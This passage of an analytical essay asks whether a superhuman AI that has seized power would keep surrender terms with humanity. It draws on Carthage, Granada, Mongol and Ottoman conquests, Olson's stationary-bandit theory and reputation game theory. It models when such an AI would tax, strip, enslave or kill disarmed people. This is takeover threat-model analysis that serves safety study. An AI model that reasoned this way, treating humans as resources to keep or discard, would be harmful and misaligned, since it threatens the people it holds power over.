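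States that race each other to build superhuman AI face a similar problem. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks a country that built such an AI alone would probably gain a decisive advantage, and that no earlier treaty could then restrain that country. Delaney stresses that rivals would have little objection to the AI itself. If its owner could guarantee to share the wealth and leave them alone, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war. One reader of the essay put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%, because it is extremely hard to disable another country's nuclear weapons reliably. The same objection applies to a misaligned AI, because F stays high while people can still do it serious damage.

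### Carthage, 149 BC

Carthage, a trading city on the coast of what is now Tunisia, had lost two major wars against Rome and given up its elephants and war fleet. It then lost an army in a war with its neighbour Massinissa, a Roman ally, and Rome declared war. The Carthaginians sent envoys to seek peace on whatever terms they could get.

Carthage's envoys offered Rome unconditional surrender. Polybius, in *The Third Punic War, 149-146 BCE*, explains that people who surrendered to Rome this way gave up their land, cities, temples and even tombs, and remained "lords of nothing whatever". The Roman Senate replied that Carthage would keep its freedom, laws, territory and property. In return, Carthage had to send 300 sons of its leading families as hostages within thirty days and obey any orders from the consuls, the Roman commanders. People in Carthage were alarmed that the reply did not mention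 the city itself. A speaker named Mago told them they should have asked about this before surrendering.

The Carthaginians sent the hostages. According to Appian's *The Punic Wars 16*, many of the hostages' mothers predicted that sending them would do the city no good, and some swam out to sea after the ships. The consuls then crossed to Africa and demanded every weapon in Carthage. The envoys asked how they were to defend themselves against Hasdrubal, a general they had condemned to death, who was camped near the city with 20,000 men. The consul Censorinus said he would take care of Hasdrubal. The Carthaginians brought out wagons carrying armour for 200,000 men, along with 2,000 catapults.

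Censorinus praised the Carthaginians' obedience, then ordered them to leave Carthage and settle at least fifteen kilometres from the sea, because Rome had decided to raze the city. This was his last order. In Appian's *The Punic Wars 17*, an envoy named Banno protests that the Senate had promised to leave Carthage free and autonomous, and asks how it could be if Rome destroyed it. Censorinus replies in *The Punic Wars 18*, "We consider you to be Carthage, not the ground and buildings". By this reasoning, the people could still live under their own laws somewhere else. He added that the sea had always tempted them into wrongdoing and that farming would be healthier for them.

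Appian wrote some three centuries later and probably composed these speeches himself, but Polybius, an experienced observer with Roman connections, was alive at the time. A Roman consul had summoned him to help with the war. On the way, he heard that Carthage had handed over the hostages and was ready to obey, so he decided that the war was over and sailed home.

Rome's demands grew as Carthage lost its means of resistance one step at a time. But Rome may never have meant to keep its word, so this is not a clean example of a commitment problem. Polybius describes the Romans as set on war and looking for a decent pretext, and Appian writes that the Senate sent the consuls secret instructions along with its public promise. The historian Adrian Goldsworthy, as quoted in Kosmos Society's *The Punic Wars Part III*, also concludes that Rome had decided to destroy its old enemy. If so, Rome already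 had reason to break its promise when it made it, and disarming Carthage just made the plan look easier to carry out.

Historians still disagree about why Rome wanted this. Vogel-Weidemann (1989), in *Carthago Delenda Est*, notes that the priest Orosius was already complaining in the fifth century AD that he could find no cause for the war. According to the notes to Kiernan's *The First Genocide* (2004), some scholars cite ship sheds and naval supplies as signs that Carthage was rearming, while others dismiss them or argue that the supplies were for merchant ships. If Carthage was rearming, Rome had a reason to think that the survivors would remain dangerous, which is part of K in the keeping condition.

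Disarming Carthage also protected Rome much less than Rome expected. Perseids' *Punic Wars* relates that on the day the order reached the city, the Carthaginian senate declared war, freed the slaves and asked Hasdrubal for help. People carried stones up to the walls to use in place of catapults. The consuls had thought an unarmed population could not resist, so they had not hurried, and the siege lasted until 146 BC. Rome then destroyed the city and enslaved the survivors. Kiernan cites a modern estimate of more than 55,000 survivors, out of a population of perhaps several hundred thousand. The Carthaginians had accepted each demand until one was too large to bear, and they had already given up their weapons by the time they refused.

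Polybius reports that some Greeks accused Rome of winning by deceit. Others replied that it had broken no oath or treaty, since the Carthaginians had surrendered everything and agreed to obey. This defence is easy to make when the terms are vague, and an AI that kept only the literal terms of its promise could argue much as Censorinus did.

### Granada, 1491

The Muslims of Granada got far better terms. Granada was the last Muslim kingdom in Spain, and by 1491 the armies of Ferdinand and Isabella, who ruled Aragon and Castile, had surrounded its capital. The kingdom's ruler, Muhammad XII, whom Spaniards called Boabdil, agreed to a treaty in November and handed over the city on 2 January 1492.

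The treaty, which L. P. Harvey discusses in detail in *Islamic Spain, 1250 to 1500* (1990), was long and specific. Muslims would keep their religion, their mosques and their property, and their own judges would try them under Islamic law. Nobody would force them to become Christians, and they could leave for North Africa if they wished. One clause even protected Christians who had converted to Islam, although the Church regarded them as apostates. Ferdinand and Isabella bound their successors as well as themselves.

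For about seven years they largely kept to it. The first archbishop of Granada, Hernando de Talavera, tried to win converts by persuasion and encouraged priests to learn Arabic. Then, in late 1499, Francisco Jiménez de Cisneros, the archbishop of Toledo, came to the city and began converting people much more aggressively. He pressured the former Christians and their children, held mass baptisms and burned Arabic books. In December the city's Muslim quarter revolted, and the revolt spread to the nearby mountains.

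The Crown's excuse was that the rebels had lost the treaty's protection by breaking it. It offered to pardon them if they accepted baptism. By 1501, after several campaigns in the mountains, most of Granada's Muslims had formally become Christians. In February 1502 the Crown ordered all remaining Muslims in Castile to convert or leave. The order covered long-established communities far from Granada, to which the excuse did not apply because they had taken no part in the revolt.

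A simple version of the commitment problem does not explain the timing well. Most of the shift in power came at once, in January 1492, when Spanish troops took over the fortress above the city. In the following years Boabdil and many other leading Muslims emigrated, leaving fewer people to organise those who remained. If a fall in F were enough to break a promise, this one should have failed long before 1499. The breach seems to have also required a newcomer and a growing impatience to make converts. The surrender had taken away the Muslims' means of enforcing the treaty, so when the rulers' priorities changed, there was little to stop them from breaking it.

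Granada's detailed terms helped its Muslims to some extent. They had seven years to sell up and leave, with their rights in writing, whereas Rome's promise to Carthage barely outlasted the handover of Carthage's weapons. But the treaty could not settle who would judge whether the Muslims had broken it. Cisneros's pressure provoked a revolt, which the Crown then used as its legal ground for cancelling the treaty. An AI could do the same if its terms protected only people who did not resist. It could make life unbearable for the survivors and treat the first act of sabotage as a breach by all of them.

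### Why civil wars rarely end in a settlement

People remember Carthage and Granada partly because they ended badly. Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) covers a much larger set of wars, from 1940 to 1990. About 55% of wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement, but only 20% of civil wars did. Most of the other civil wars ended when one side was wiped out, driven out or forced to give in.

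About 42% of those civil wars had formal peace negotiations, roughly twice the share that ended in a settlement. Walter argues that the talks broke down over what would happen after the signing. When a war between states ends, each state usually keeps its army and withdraws behind its own border. After a civil war, both sides have to live under one government, so the rebels normally have to disband their forces and give up the territory they hold. They can then neither enforce the agreement nor easily survive an attack. Many chose to keep fighting, even after agreeing on the political issues. Settlements held when an outside power promised to protect the rebels during the transition, and usually failed without such a promise.

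This fits Fearon's theory well. The fighters could often agree on how to divide power, but they could not keep themselves safe while they disarmed. People who surrendered to an AI would be in the rebels' position, without an outside power to protect them.

The figures are limited evidence about betrayal. Outside powers may have chosen to back the settlements that were most likely to hold anyway. Walter also counts how often settlements succeeded, not how often the stronger side attacked people who had disarmed. And the figures can't show whether rebels who kept fighting because they feared a massacre would have been massacred if they had disarmed.

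## Sparing people because they are useful

People who have given up their weapons can usually still work, which may give the victor a reason to keep them alive. A ruler has this reason when his subjects' future output is worth more to him than what he would gain by killing them or taking everything they own. Suppose he can take an amount t from them every year, and a gain next year is worth δ times as much to him as the same gain now. Sparing them is then worth t/(1 − δ) in all, which is U in the keeping condition. If t is 4 and δ is 0.9, U is 40, so he does better to leave them working if killing them or seizing everything they own would gain him less than 40 today.

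### Roving and stationary bandits

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known account of this motive in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He describes a puzzle from China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country, taxed people heavily, and kept much of the money. Yet most people under one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, seem to have much preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought, even though those bandits soon went away.

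Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything he can carry, so people who expect his visits have little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit takes only part of what people produce, through regular taxes, and keeps other thieves out. People can keep the rest, so they work and save, and over the years he collects far more than he could by plundering. Because his subjects are a source of taxes, he also has an incentive to stop anyone from killing or maiming them. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk. This comparison offers the subjects limited reassurance, because ranchers also decide when to slaughter their cattle.

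Such a ruler sets taxes at whatever rate brings in the most money. If that rate is one third, he gets a third of any growth in the country's income, so he will keep spending on order and public works until another dollar of spending raises that income by only three dollars. His subjects live better than they would under roving bandits, but he leaves them only as much as maximizes his own gain.

A useful person is worth sparing whether or not anyone has promised to spare them. Feng would have had the same reason to protect farmers who had never surrendered to him, and swearing an oath to them would not have made their crops more valuable. Likewise, an AI that spares people only for their work is not doing so because it promised to, even if it does exactly what it promised.

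Olson still expects such a ruler to promise not to seize people's property, because those who trust the promise will invest more, which gives him more to tax. But no court can overrule an autocrat, and any autocrat may come to care only about the near future. One who thinks only about the next year gains by seizing anything worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. For this reason, Olson writes, an autocrat's promises are "never completely credible".

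In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats stationary bandits as something like profit-maximisers, which Stalin and Mao were not. Both ruled for decades over people whose work they needed, and their policies killed millions of them. An AI that pursued its goals efficiently might be closer to Olson's bandit than they were, but it would also notice sooner when its subjects used more resources than their work produced.

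### Thompson's model

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies Olson's idea to an AI far more capable than people. The AI gives human welfare no weight and wants resources for its own purpose. In Thompson's example, it wants zinc that people own so it can make paperclips. Thompson then gradually weakens people's position and asks at each step whether the AI would still hold back.

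At the start, governments can still punish the AI. The AI most prefers to steal the zinc without being punished, then to buy it, and least prefers to steal it and be punished. If it steals, people can accept the loss or pay to recover the zinc and punish the AI, perhaps by capping its electricity or computing power. They will punish it only if that costs them less than the theft does. The AI can predict this, so it buys the zinc when the threat of punishment is credible and steals it when it isn't. This protection comes from E in the keeping condition, not from U.

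Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and that people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. The AI now chooses between stealing everything and skimming a share. Call what it gets by stealing everything at once S, what it gets by skimming in each period T, and what remains for it to take in each period after people have left L. Thompson assumes that S is larger than T and T is larger than L, and that paying for the zinc would leave the AI with less than any of these. Skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), while stealing is worth S now and L in every later period. The AI therefore skims if

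δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − L).

If S = 10, T = 4 and L = 1, skimming yields at least as much as stealing only when δ is at least 0.67. An AI with a δ of 0.9 gets 40 by skimming and 19 by stealing, but one with a δ of 0.5 gets 8 by skimming and 11 by stealing.

Rivals help people here only because they compete for workers peacefully. Olson points out that when war makes a ruler unsure which territory he will hold, he plans less far ahead for each part of it, and in the extreme case he behaves like a roving bandit. AIs at war with one another might take everything people have to keep it from the enemy.

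If there is only one AI, or if the AIs collude, people have nowhere to go. The condition for restraint stays the same, but L now arises because people who have lost everything see little point in producing much again. An AI with enough patience will tax them rather than take everything. Thompson expects it to be very patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share if that led people to produce enough extra zinc. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, arguing that an AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education if this raised the long-run value of what it could take from them.

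Finally, Thompson takes away the AI's long-term stake, so that it has only one opportunity to take anything. If people produce a lot, it will steal the lot. They therefore produce only enough to live on, and the AI can get more only by paying in advance for goods they will make later. Its order of preference is to steal a large output, to buy one, to leave people alone, and to steal the little they need to live. It pays in advance if

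δ ≥ (value of leaving people alone)/(value of buying).

If those values are 2 and 4, δ must be at least 0.5. Otherwise, the AI ignores people and they go on living at subsistence level. Thompson adapted this case from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

The last case generously assumes that the AI can rob people or pay them but can't threaten to kill those who refuse to work. In the surrender scenario, the AI has a pathogen that lets it make this threat. The case also assumes that an AI with no use for people's output has no better use for the land they live on.

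Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. That isn't fully reassuring, because an AI might not always want what people produce.

### When human work loses its value

Thompson defends that assumption in a footnote, using the economic idea of comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than people at making zinc may benefit from leaving that work to people, because it could then use its processing power for harder problems, such as designing tiny machines or engineering for space travel.

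Suppose a robot can make either 10 units of zinc or 10 chips in a day, while a person can make 1 unit of zinc and no chips. By making that unit, the person frees a tenth of the robot's day, enough time to make one chip. Thompson's argument works up to this point, but the person also uses food, land and electricity. If the AI could use the same resources to build and run a fifth of a robot, it would give up two chips a day to keep the person alive and gain only one.

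While the AI can't build more robots, it has no better use for those resources, so sparing the person is a net gain of one chip. Comparative advantage therefore protects people only as long as robots are scarce, and robotic self-sufficiency would end that scarcity. Olson describes a similar case among hunter-gatherers, who had little or no incentive to keep slaves because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile.

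With the same numbers as before (S = 10, T = 4 and L = 1), the patience condition can show how this protection fades. If all three lost value at the same rate, the condition would not change. But some of what the AI could seize, say 4 of the 10, is land, metal and power stations, which stay valuable whatever human work is worth. The other 6, and all of T and L, fall with the value of human output.

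Stripping people of everything is also different from killing them. Suppose living people use land and energy worth 0.2 to the AI each period. If the AI taxes them, it gets T − 0.2 each period. If it kills them, it gets S once and nothing more from them, but they stop using land and energy. The table gives the lowest δ at which taxing is better for the AI.

| Value of human output | S | T | L | δ needed to tax rather than strip | δ needed to tax rather than kill |
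|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 7 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 4.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.993 | No δ is high enough |

If stripping is the only alternative, a patient enough AI will always prefer to tax, because even a tiny income adds up over an endless future. This no longer holds if people need upkeep. Once their output falls below 5% of its original value, their upkeep uses more in each period than the AI collects from them. A more patient AI then has less reason to keep them, because it gives more weight to future years of upkeep.

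Long life doesn't guarantee a high δ either. If an AI can use seized resources to double its factories within a year, a unit of resources today is worth two next year, so its δ is at most 0.5 however long it expects to exist. With the numbers above, it would take everything people have, even while their work kept its full value. But during such a boom, the AI might also need human workers badly enough for the taxes to grow as fast as the factories.

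Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI, which would have little reason to steal from people but might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. But they might not be able to, because an AI that needs nothing from people is hard to bribe, and one that wants something they own may find it easier to take it than to trade for it.

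### Captured cities

Olson's theory suggests that conquerors who mean to stay will treat a captured city better than those who are passing through. Smith and Gray's conference draft *Barbarians Through the Gate* (2024) tests this on 820 captures of cities in Europe and Asia between 1 and 1500 CE. The captures come from an existing dataset of historical battles.

They coded plunder in two ways. The strict measure counts only captures where the sources explicitly describe widespread looting, which is about 20% of them. The looser measure adds captures where the sources only imply looting, for instance by describing how the victors abused the inhabitants, and this raises the share to about 45%. They coded destruction separately, for cities that the sources describe in terms such as "left in ruins".

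They also separated two kinds of mobility that discussions of roving bandits usually treat as one. Group mobility measures whether a whole people and its rulers were on the move or had settled less than thirty years earlier. Force mobility measures whether the army relied on troops who could travel faster or further than foot soldiers, such as steppe cavalry or Viking crews. The Visigoths, for example, were a migrating people with a slow army, while the later Ottomans had a settled state with a fast army.

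In the 2024 draft, cities that fell to mobile armies were about 27 percentage points more likely to suffer large-scale destruction, after accounting for region, century, terrain and distance from the conqueror's own territory. Group mobility added only about 4 points, which could easily be chance. Mobile armies raised the likelihood of plunder by 26 points on the looser measure and by 9 points on the strict one, though the latter estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

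The published version, Smith and Gray (2025), in *Enemy Through the Gates*, extends the period to 1799. It again finds that the army's mobility robustly predicts what the authors call rapacious extraction, while the mobility of the faction or its ruler does not.

The draft's data have serious gaps. About 46% of the captures are in Europe and only 7% in East Asia, because the data rely on English-language histories. The regressions use between 357 and 392 captures, fewer than half the total. If chroniclers wrote more harshly about steppe horsemen than about other armies, the coding will reflect their prejudice. Most importantly for surrender offers, the regressions do not separate cities that surrendered on terms from cities that fell by storm, so they can't show whether conquerors kept their promises. A conqueror can also burn a city and spare its people, or do the reverse.

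Smith and Gray explain the result by what soldiers could do if their ruler forbade plunder. Horsemen could ride off and raid on their own, or join a rival who would let them loot. Foot soldiers were easier to catch and less useful to a new ruler. A ruler with a mobile army therefore had to allow plunder even when he would rather have collected taxes. Tughril I, who founded the Seljuk Empire in the eleventh century, wanted to govern the cities he captured, but his followers claimed a right to loot them. Attila the Hun needed a victory with plenty of plunder in Italy in 452, after a defeat in Gaul had put his leadership in question.

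This explanation is plausible, but the draft does not measure desertion or threats to desert. The draft gives another reason for burning a city, which is to keep rivals from profiting from it.

An AI whose robots all ran copies of itself would have no soldiers to satisfy. As long as the copies shared its goals, they would gain nothing by deserting, so it could protect people it wanted to tax more reliably than Tughril could. But it might face similar pressure while it still needed human collaborators, who could ask for their neighbours' property in return for their help. It might also have to work through other AIs with goals of their own. Thompson mentions an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that an AI might refrain from seizing everything because it couldn't control the AIs it would have to delegate the job to.

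An AI without such pressures would follow its own interests more closely than most human rulers have been able to. People would be safer from it only while their work was valuable.

### Constantinople after 1453

The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II captured Constantinople, the Byzantine capital, on 29 May 1453. He wanted the city for his own capital, so he had good reason to preserve it. But according to Macmillan's *1453 in Constantinople*, Islamic law entitled his soldiers to three days of plunder, which Mehmed was reluctant to allow. He also needed the army's goodwill. An Ottoman contemporary quoted in Inalcik's *Mehmed the Conqueror (1432-1481) and His Time* wrote that a naval defeat during the siege had caused "despair and disorder" among the troops.

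The soldiers plundered the city for the full three days Mehmed had promised them, according to Vasilief in *Constantine XI (1449-1453) and the capture of Constantinople*, though some modern historians think Mehmed stopped the plunder after one. Istanbul Tarihi's *Sultan Mehmed the Conqueror’s Istanbul* reproduces the figures of Kritovoulos, a Greek historian who worked for Mehmed, of about 4,000 dead and a little over 50,000 captives. İnalcık (1990), in *İstanbul*, puts the number of people enslaved and removed from the city lower, at more than 30,000.

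Many more people became captives than died, which fits the idea that people were spared because they were useful. Edward Gibbon, in a passage of his history that CCEL reproduces, wrote that a conqueror's reward came from the service, sale or ransom of his captives. Soldiers could sell their prisoners, so they had a reason not to kill them. But the soldiers' interest in the prisoners ended with the sale, while Mehmed would have to govern an empty city.

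Mehmed began trying to repopulate the city almost at once. Istanbul Tarihi recounts that he settled his own share of the captives, one fifth of the total, along the harbour, and gave them houses and a temporary exemption from taxes. He offered free houses to any Turks who would come, but many of them soon left the ruined city. In June he ordered officials to bring in 5,000 households by September. When fewer came, he forced people to move from Bursa. He later settled captives from Serbia, the Aegean islands and the Peloponnese in and around the city and forbade them to leave. In January 1454 he appointed a patriarch, the head of the Orthodox Church, partly to attract Greeks who had fled. İnalcık writes that within a few decades the city had become the largest in Europe.

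Olson's theory explains these efforts well. Mehmed gave up some revenue at first and later ruled a great city. But his interest in having subjects did not protect all his potential subjects. He planned to give houses and land to some of the captured Byzantine nobles, but had the nobles executed after his advisers warned that they would plot to recover what they had lost. He is said to have regretted it later and punished the advisers. In the keeping condition, the nobles' U was positive, but Mehmed came to think that the danger they posed made K higher.

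Kritovoulos writes that during the siege of Constantinople, forty men in a small fort at Therapia, outside the city, surrendered and told Mehmed he could do as he pleased with them, and he impaled them. Kritovoulos generally wrote favourably about Mehmed, so he had little reason to invent this. Forty more subjects were worth very little to a sultan who was about to capture a city of tens of thousands.

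Many of the people who later made Constantinople prosperous had not lived there before the siege. The surviving part of a 1455 survey lists 83 households in one district, only 3 of them Greek. Istanbul Tarihi identifies only one district in that part of the survey where Greeks were still the majority. Mehmed needed a large population, but he could get much of it from elsewhere. An AI that wanted busy cities after robotic self-sufficiency could fill them with robots.

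## Keeping terms so that others will surrender

A conqueror who has no use for the people of one city may still spare them so that the next city will surrender. If people there see that he kept his word, they are more likely to open their gates, which saves him another siege. In the keeping condition this is R, the value of a reputation for keeping terms. Unlike usefulness, reputation gives him a reason to spare people because he promised to, since people elsewhere will compare what he does with what he said.

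### A row of cities

Suppose a city has surrendered in return for its people's lives. If the conqueror kills them anyway, he gains 1, in loot, land and freedom from having to guard them. Each later city that surrenders leaves him better off by 0.5 than if he had to storm it, even after he has kept terms there. His discount factor δ is 0.9 for each step into the future, and if he breaks his word once, no city will ever surrender to him again. With n surrenders still to come, keeping his word is worth

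R = 0.5(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

If two surrenders are still to come, they are worth 0.45 + 0.405 = 0.855 to him, which is less than 1, so he betrays the city. If three are still to come, they are worth 1.22, so he keeps terms. Whether the city's people survive therefore depends on how many other cities are still holding out, even though the promise is the same in both cases.

These sums assume he would keep terms with the later cities too. A more cynical conqueror might wait for one more surrender and then break his word, which would be worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, also more than the 1 he gets by betraying people now. If cities judged him only by his record, he would keep every promise until the last city surrendered, and then kill everyone in it.

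People in the last city know that he has no further surrenders to win by keeping his terms, so they expect him to betray them and they fight. Because the last city will fight regardless, keeping terms with the city before it would not win him another surrender either. He would betray that city too, so it also fights. The same reasoning applies to each earlier city, back to the first, and none of them surrenders.

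The economist Reinhard Selten found this problem in a story about a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town a rival may open a shop, and the store can either share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. A price war in the last town would frighten off nobody, so the store won't start one there. The same reasoning then applies to the town before it, and so on back to the first, so the store never starts a price war at all, even though a few early ones seem an obvious way to frighten off later rivals.

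Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt is enough to change this. Suppose the rivals think there is a small chance that the store enjoys price wars. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight price wars too, because sharing a market even once would reveal that it is ordinary. In their example, a one-in-a-thousand chance keeps rivals out as long as more than ten towns remain.

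The same method works for the row of cities. Suppose each city surrenders only if it thinks it has at least an even chance of being spared, and people put the chance that the conqueror is honest at one in ten. A dishonest conqueror will then keep terms with every city that has at least four more after it. The fourth city from the end still surrenders, with an 80% chance that he spares it. Each of the last three cities has only an even chance of being spared and may fight instead. If people had put the chance of an honest conqueror at one in a thousand, a dishonest one would be certain to keep terms only with cities that had at least ten more after them.

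*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), a companion paper, finds that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it and the less time passes between uses. Building one can also take surprisingly few fights. If rivals could earn three quarters as much elsewhere, and think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store always fights, a store that does will face at most four of them, however many are waiting. If they think the chance is one in a billion, it will face at most fourteen.

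Milgrom and Roberts also describe a case in which a rival knows the store is bluffing, and the store knows this, but the rival still stays out. The store will fight anyway because it isn't sure what the next rival knows. Similarly, a city might safely surrender to a conqueror it knew to be a liar if he thought other cities might still believe him.

These results depend heavily on what people suspect. Kreps and Wilson admit that modellers could probably get any result they wanted by choosing the initial doubt cleverly enough, and that game theory gives no rule for choosing it. A conqueror has a reason to act honourably if cities suspect he might be honourable, but he may do better to act like a monster if they suspect he might be one. Real conquerors often wanted to be known as honourable to people who yielded and monstrous to people who did not.

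### The custom of siege

European armies turned this into a custom. The Lieber Institute's *The Sack of Cities* (2026), by the historian Gavin Daly, explains that a besieged town could expect protection if it surrendered in time. If it refused once the attackers had breached its walls, the garrison and the inhabitants lost that protection, and attackers who stormed the town could lawfully kill the garrison and sack the place. A sack usually meant plunder, and often murder and rape. People justified this as vengeance for the attackers' losses, a reward for the men who stormed the breach, and a warning to other towns.

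*Surrender in Medieval Europe* (Gillingham, 2012) stresses how long this ancient practice lasted and connects it to the enormous loss of life that a besieger risked in an assault. A breach in the wall also made a good deadline for surrender, because both sides could see it. Before the breach, the besieger gained a lot from a surrender and could offer generous terms. Once his men had fought their way in, he had already suffered the losses that the terms were supposed to prevent.

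By the eighteenth century, most besieged garrisons in western Europe surrendered on decent terms as soon as the attackers had made a usable breach. In 1810 Napoleon ordered his garrisons to keep fighting after a breach. In Spain, British troops under Wellington had to storm Ciudad Rodrigo and Badajoz in 1812 and San Sebastián in 1813. Each time they spared the French garrison but sacked the town, whose Spanish inhabitants they were supposed to be liberating. Daly puts the civilian dead at Badajoz at around 125, far fewer than the sack's reputation suggests.

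This was useless as a warning to others, because the French soldiers who had chosen to resist survived, while the people who suffered had no say in that choice. Wellington recognized this, writing in an 1820 letter that if he had killed the garrison of Ciudad Rodrigo, he would probably have saved 5,000 men at Badajoz.

Law eventually replaced the custom. The Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in 1863 during the American Civil War, made sacking a town punishable by death, even after an assault. The Hague Convention of 1899 also banned the pillage of towns taken by assault. Article 35 of its regulations required both sides to scrupulously observe capitulations, the formal agreements under which troops or fortresses surrender.

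The Hague rules gave a town's people a right not to be plundered whether or not the town surrendered, whereas under the earlier custom their safety depended on surrendering. The rules also required an army to keep its terms even if no other town would find out that it had broken them. An AI that offered people their lives in return for surrender would be going back to the older custom, in which people who resist have no claim to mercy and those who surrender are protected only by the victor's interest in having its later promises believed.

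### Bukhara and Samarkand, 1220

The Mongols are often said to have followed this principle in their conquests. The legal scholar Samuel White, in a post for the Lieber Institute's *Laws of Yesterday's Wars Symposium*, describes a Mongol rule that declarations of war had to promise to spare people who submitted. The Great Khan Möngke told his brother Hülegü to treat kindly everyone who obeyed and to humiliate whoever resisted. White argues that the Mongols valued keeping one's word above all else in war. But much of his evidence comes from *The Secret History of the Mongols*, a Mongol account of Genghis Khan's life, which is better evidence of what the Mongols admired than of what their armies did.

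Genghis Khan invaded the Khwarazmian Empire, which ruled much of Central Asia and Iran, in 1219. The most detailed account is *The World-Conqueror* by Juvaini, a Persian official in the Mongol government who wrote it about forty years later. He had good access to witnesses and strong reason not to offend his employers, but he records many Mongol atrocities.

The first small towns fit the model well. At Zarnuq, an envoy promised the townspeople that their lives and property would be safe if they submitted. They made him agree to answer personally if anyone came to harm. Genghis Khan spared them, but he levelled the citadel and took the young men to help attack Bukhara. At Nur, the people agreed to leave their houses to be looted and keep only what they needed to live and farm. Juvaini writes that the Mongols kept to this and "did no harm to any of them". The khan then asked for 1,500 dinars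 in tax, and the town raised half of it from women's earrings.

Nearly all of the empire's great cities were still unconquered then, and Bukhara was next. Most of its troops marched out, and the Mongols destroyed them. The townspeople then opened the gates, but some soldiers went on fighting from the citadel. To get them out, Genghis Khan burned most of the town and drove the inhabitants against the citadel walls. When the citadel fell, his men killed the Turkic soldiers and every male of their people taller than the butt of a whip, more than 30,000 according to Juvaini, and enslaved their women and small children.

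Genghis Khan spared the lives of Bukhara's townspeople but conscripted the men who were fit enough for the attack on Samarkand. Juvaini's *The World-Conqueror* records no promise to Bukhara that he clearly broke. But the people who had opened the gates lost their homes, and many had to fill a moat under fire. Foreign Exchanges' *Today in Central Asian history* gives a harsher account, in which the Mongols enslaved almost everyone they did not kill.

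On the way to Samarkand, the Mongols left villages alone if they submitted and besieged those that did not. The city fell in 1220, probably in March. After two days of fighting, the city's chief judge and other religious leaders went out to Genghis Khan, came back encouraged by his promises and opened a gate. He let them and more than 50,000 people under their protection stay in the city. The Mongols made the other residents leave while they looted it, and killed anyone they found hiding.

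The citadel held out a little longer. When the Mongols took it, they shaved the front of the Turkic soldiers' heads in the Mongol style to calm them, presumably by making them think they were joining the army. That night the Mongols killed them all. From the surviving townspeople, they took 30,000 craftsmen and as many young men for the army, and let the rest go home for a ransom of 200,000 dinars. They later came back for more men so often that, in Juvaini's view, they ruined the region.

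In both cities the Mongols let most of the townspeople live and killed the soldiers. R roughly predicts this, but usefulness also explains much of it. The Mongols needed craftsmen, taxpayers and men to push in front of them at the next siege, and the soldiers were the most likely to fight again.

After a revolt in 1238–39, the Mongols came close to killing everyone in Bukhara. A governor, Mahmud Yalavach, talked them out of it, partly by asking how they could destroy a city they had spent so long restoring. By then the region had hardly any cities left to persuade to surrender, but the governor could appeal to the value of Bukhara itself.

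### Merv, 1221

Merv, in what is now Turkmenistan, fits the model much less well. Its leaders first sent the Mongols tokens of submission. A faction that wanted to fight then took over, killed a cleric who favoured the Mongols, and paraded about sixty captured Mongols through the streets before executing them. Genghis Khan's son Tolui arrived with an army on 25 February 1221. He spent six days inspecting the walls and fought off sorties on the seventh day.

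The next morning the governor, Mujir al-Mulk, asked for terms. According to *The World-Conqueror*, he was "reassured by fair words and promises" and went to Tolui with presents. Tolui had him list the city's 200 richest and most prominent people, and the Mongols tortured or questioned them until they gave up their buried money. The population took four days to leave the city, and the Mongols then killed everyone except 400 artisans and some children.

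An army's rearguard later found about 5,000 survivors, told each to bring out a skirtful of grain, and killed most of them too. People drifted back, and in November they revolted. The Mongols retook the city more than once. One commander had a man give the call to prayer so that people would come out of hiding.

Juvaini's numbers for Merv are not credible. He reports that a respected nobleman and some companions counted the dead for thirteen days and nights and reached more than 1.3 million, which would mean counting more than one body a second without a break. He then says the Mongols killed another 100,000 people in the same city within a year or so. He did refuse to record the death toll he had heard for Gurganj, another great city, because he did not believe it. Foreign Exchanges suggests that the dead at Merv probably numbered in the hundreds of thousands, but that is still a guess.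 The evidence for the promise itself is the word of a writer born after the events.

If Tolui did make that promise, he broke it before he had reached Nishapur and Herat, two of the largest cities in the region. One possible reason is that K was unusually high, because Jalal al-Din, the heir to the Khwarazmian throne, was still raising armies nearby. According to Juvaini, the people of Balkh met Genghis Khan with presents, but the Mongols killed them anyway because no one's submission could be trusted while the prince was at large. Juvaini's account may also be wrong, since the Daoist master Changchun, who passed Balkh in 1222, heard that its people had recently rebelled.

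Another reason is that people elsewhere could interpret the massacre in two ways, because Merv had resisted before it surrendered. Someone in Herat might have concluded that Mongol promises were worthless, or that Merv had surrendered too late. Foreign Exchanges still gives the second interpretation, listing Merv among cities that the Mongols destroyed because they resisted and not mentioning a promise. A conqueror can break his word with little damage to his reputation if he can blame some act of resistance.

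Herat surrendered to Tolui, and he largely spared its people. It then rebelled against the official he left in charge. After a siege of several months, another Mongol general took the city in June 1222 and massacred its people. The death toll in the chronicles that *Mongol invasion of Khorasan* draws on is 1.6 to 2.4 million, which is again far too high. So the massacre at Merv did not stop Herat from surrendering, though it may have made people quicker to rebel after they surrendered.

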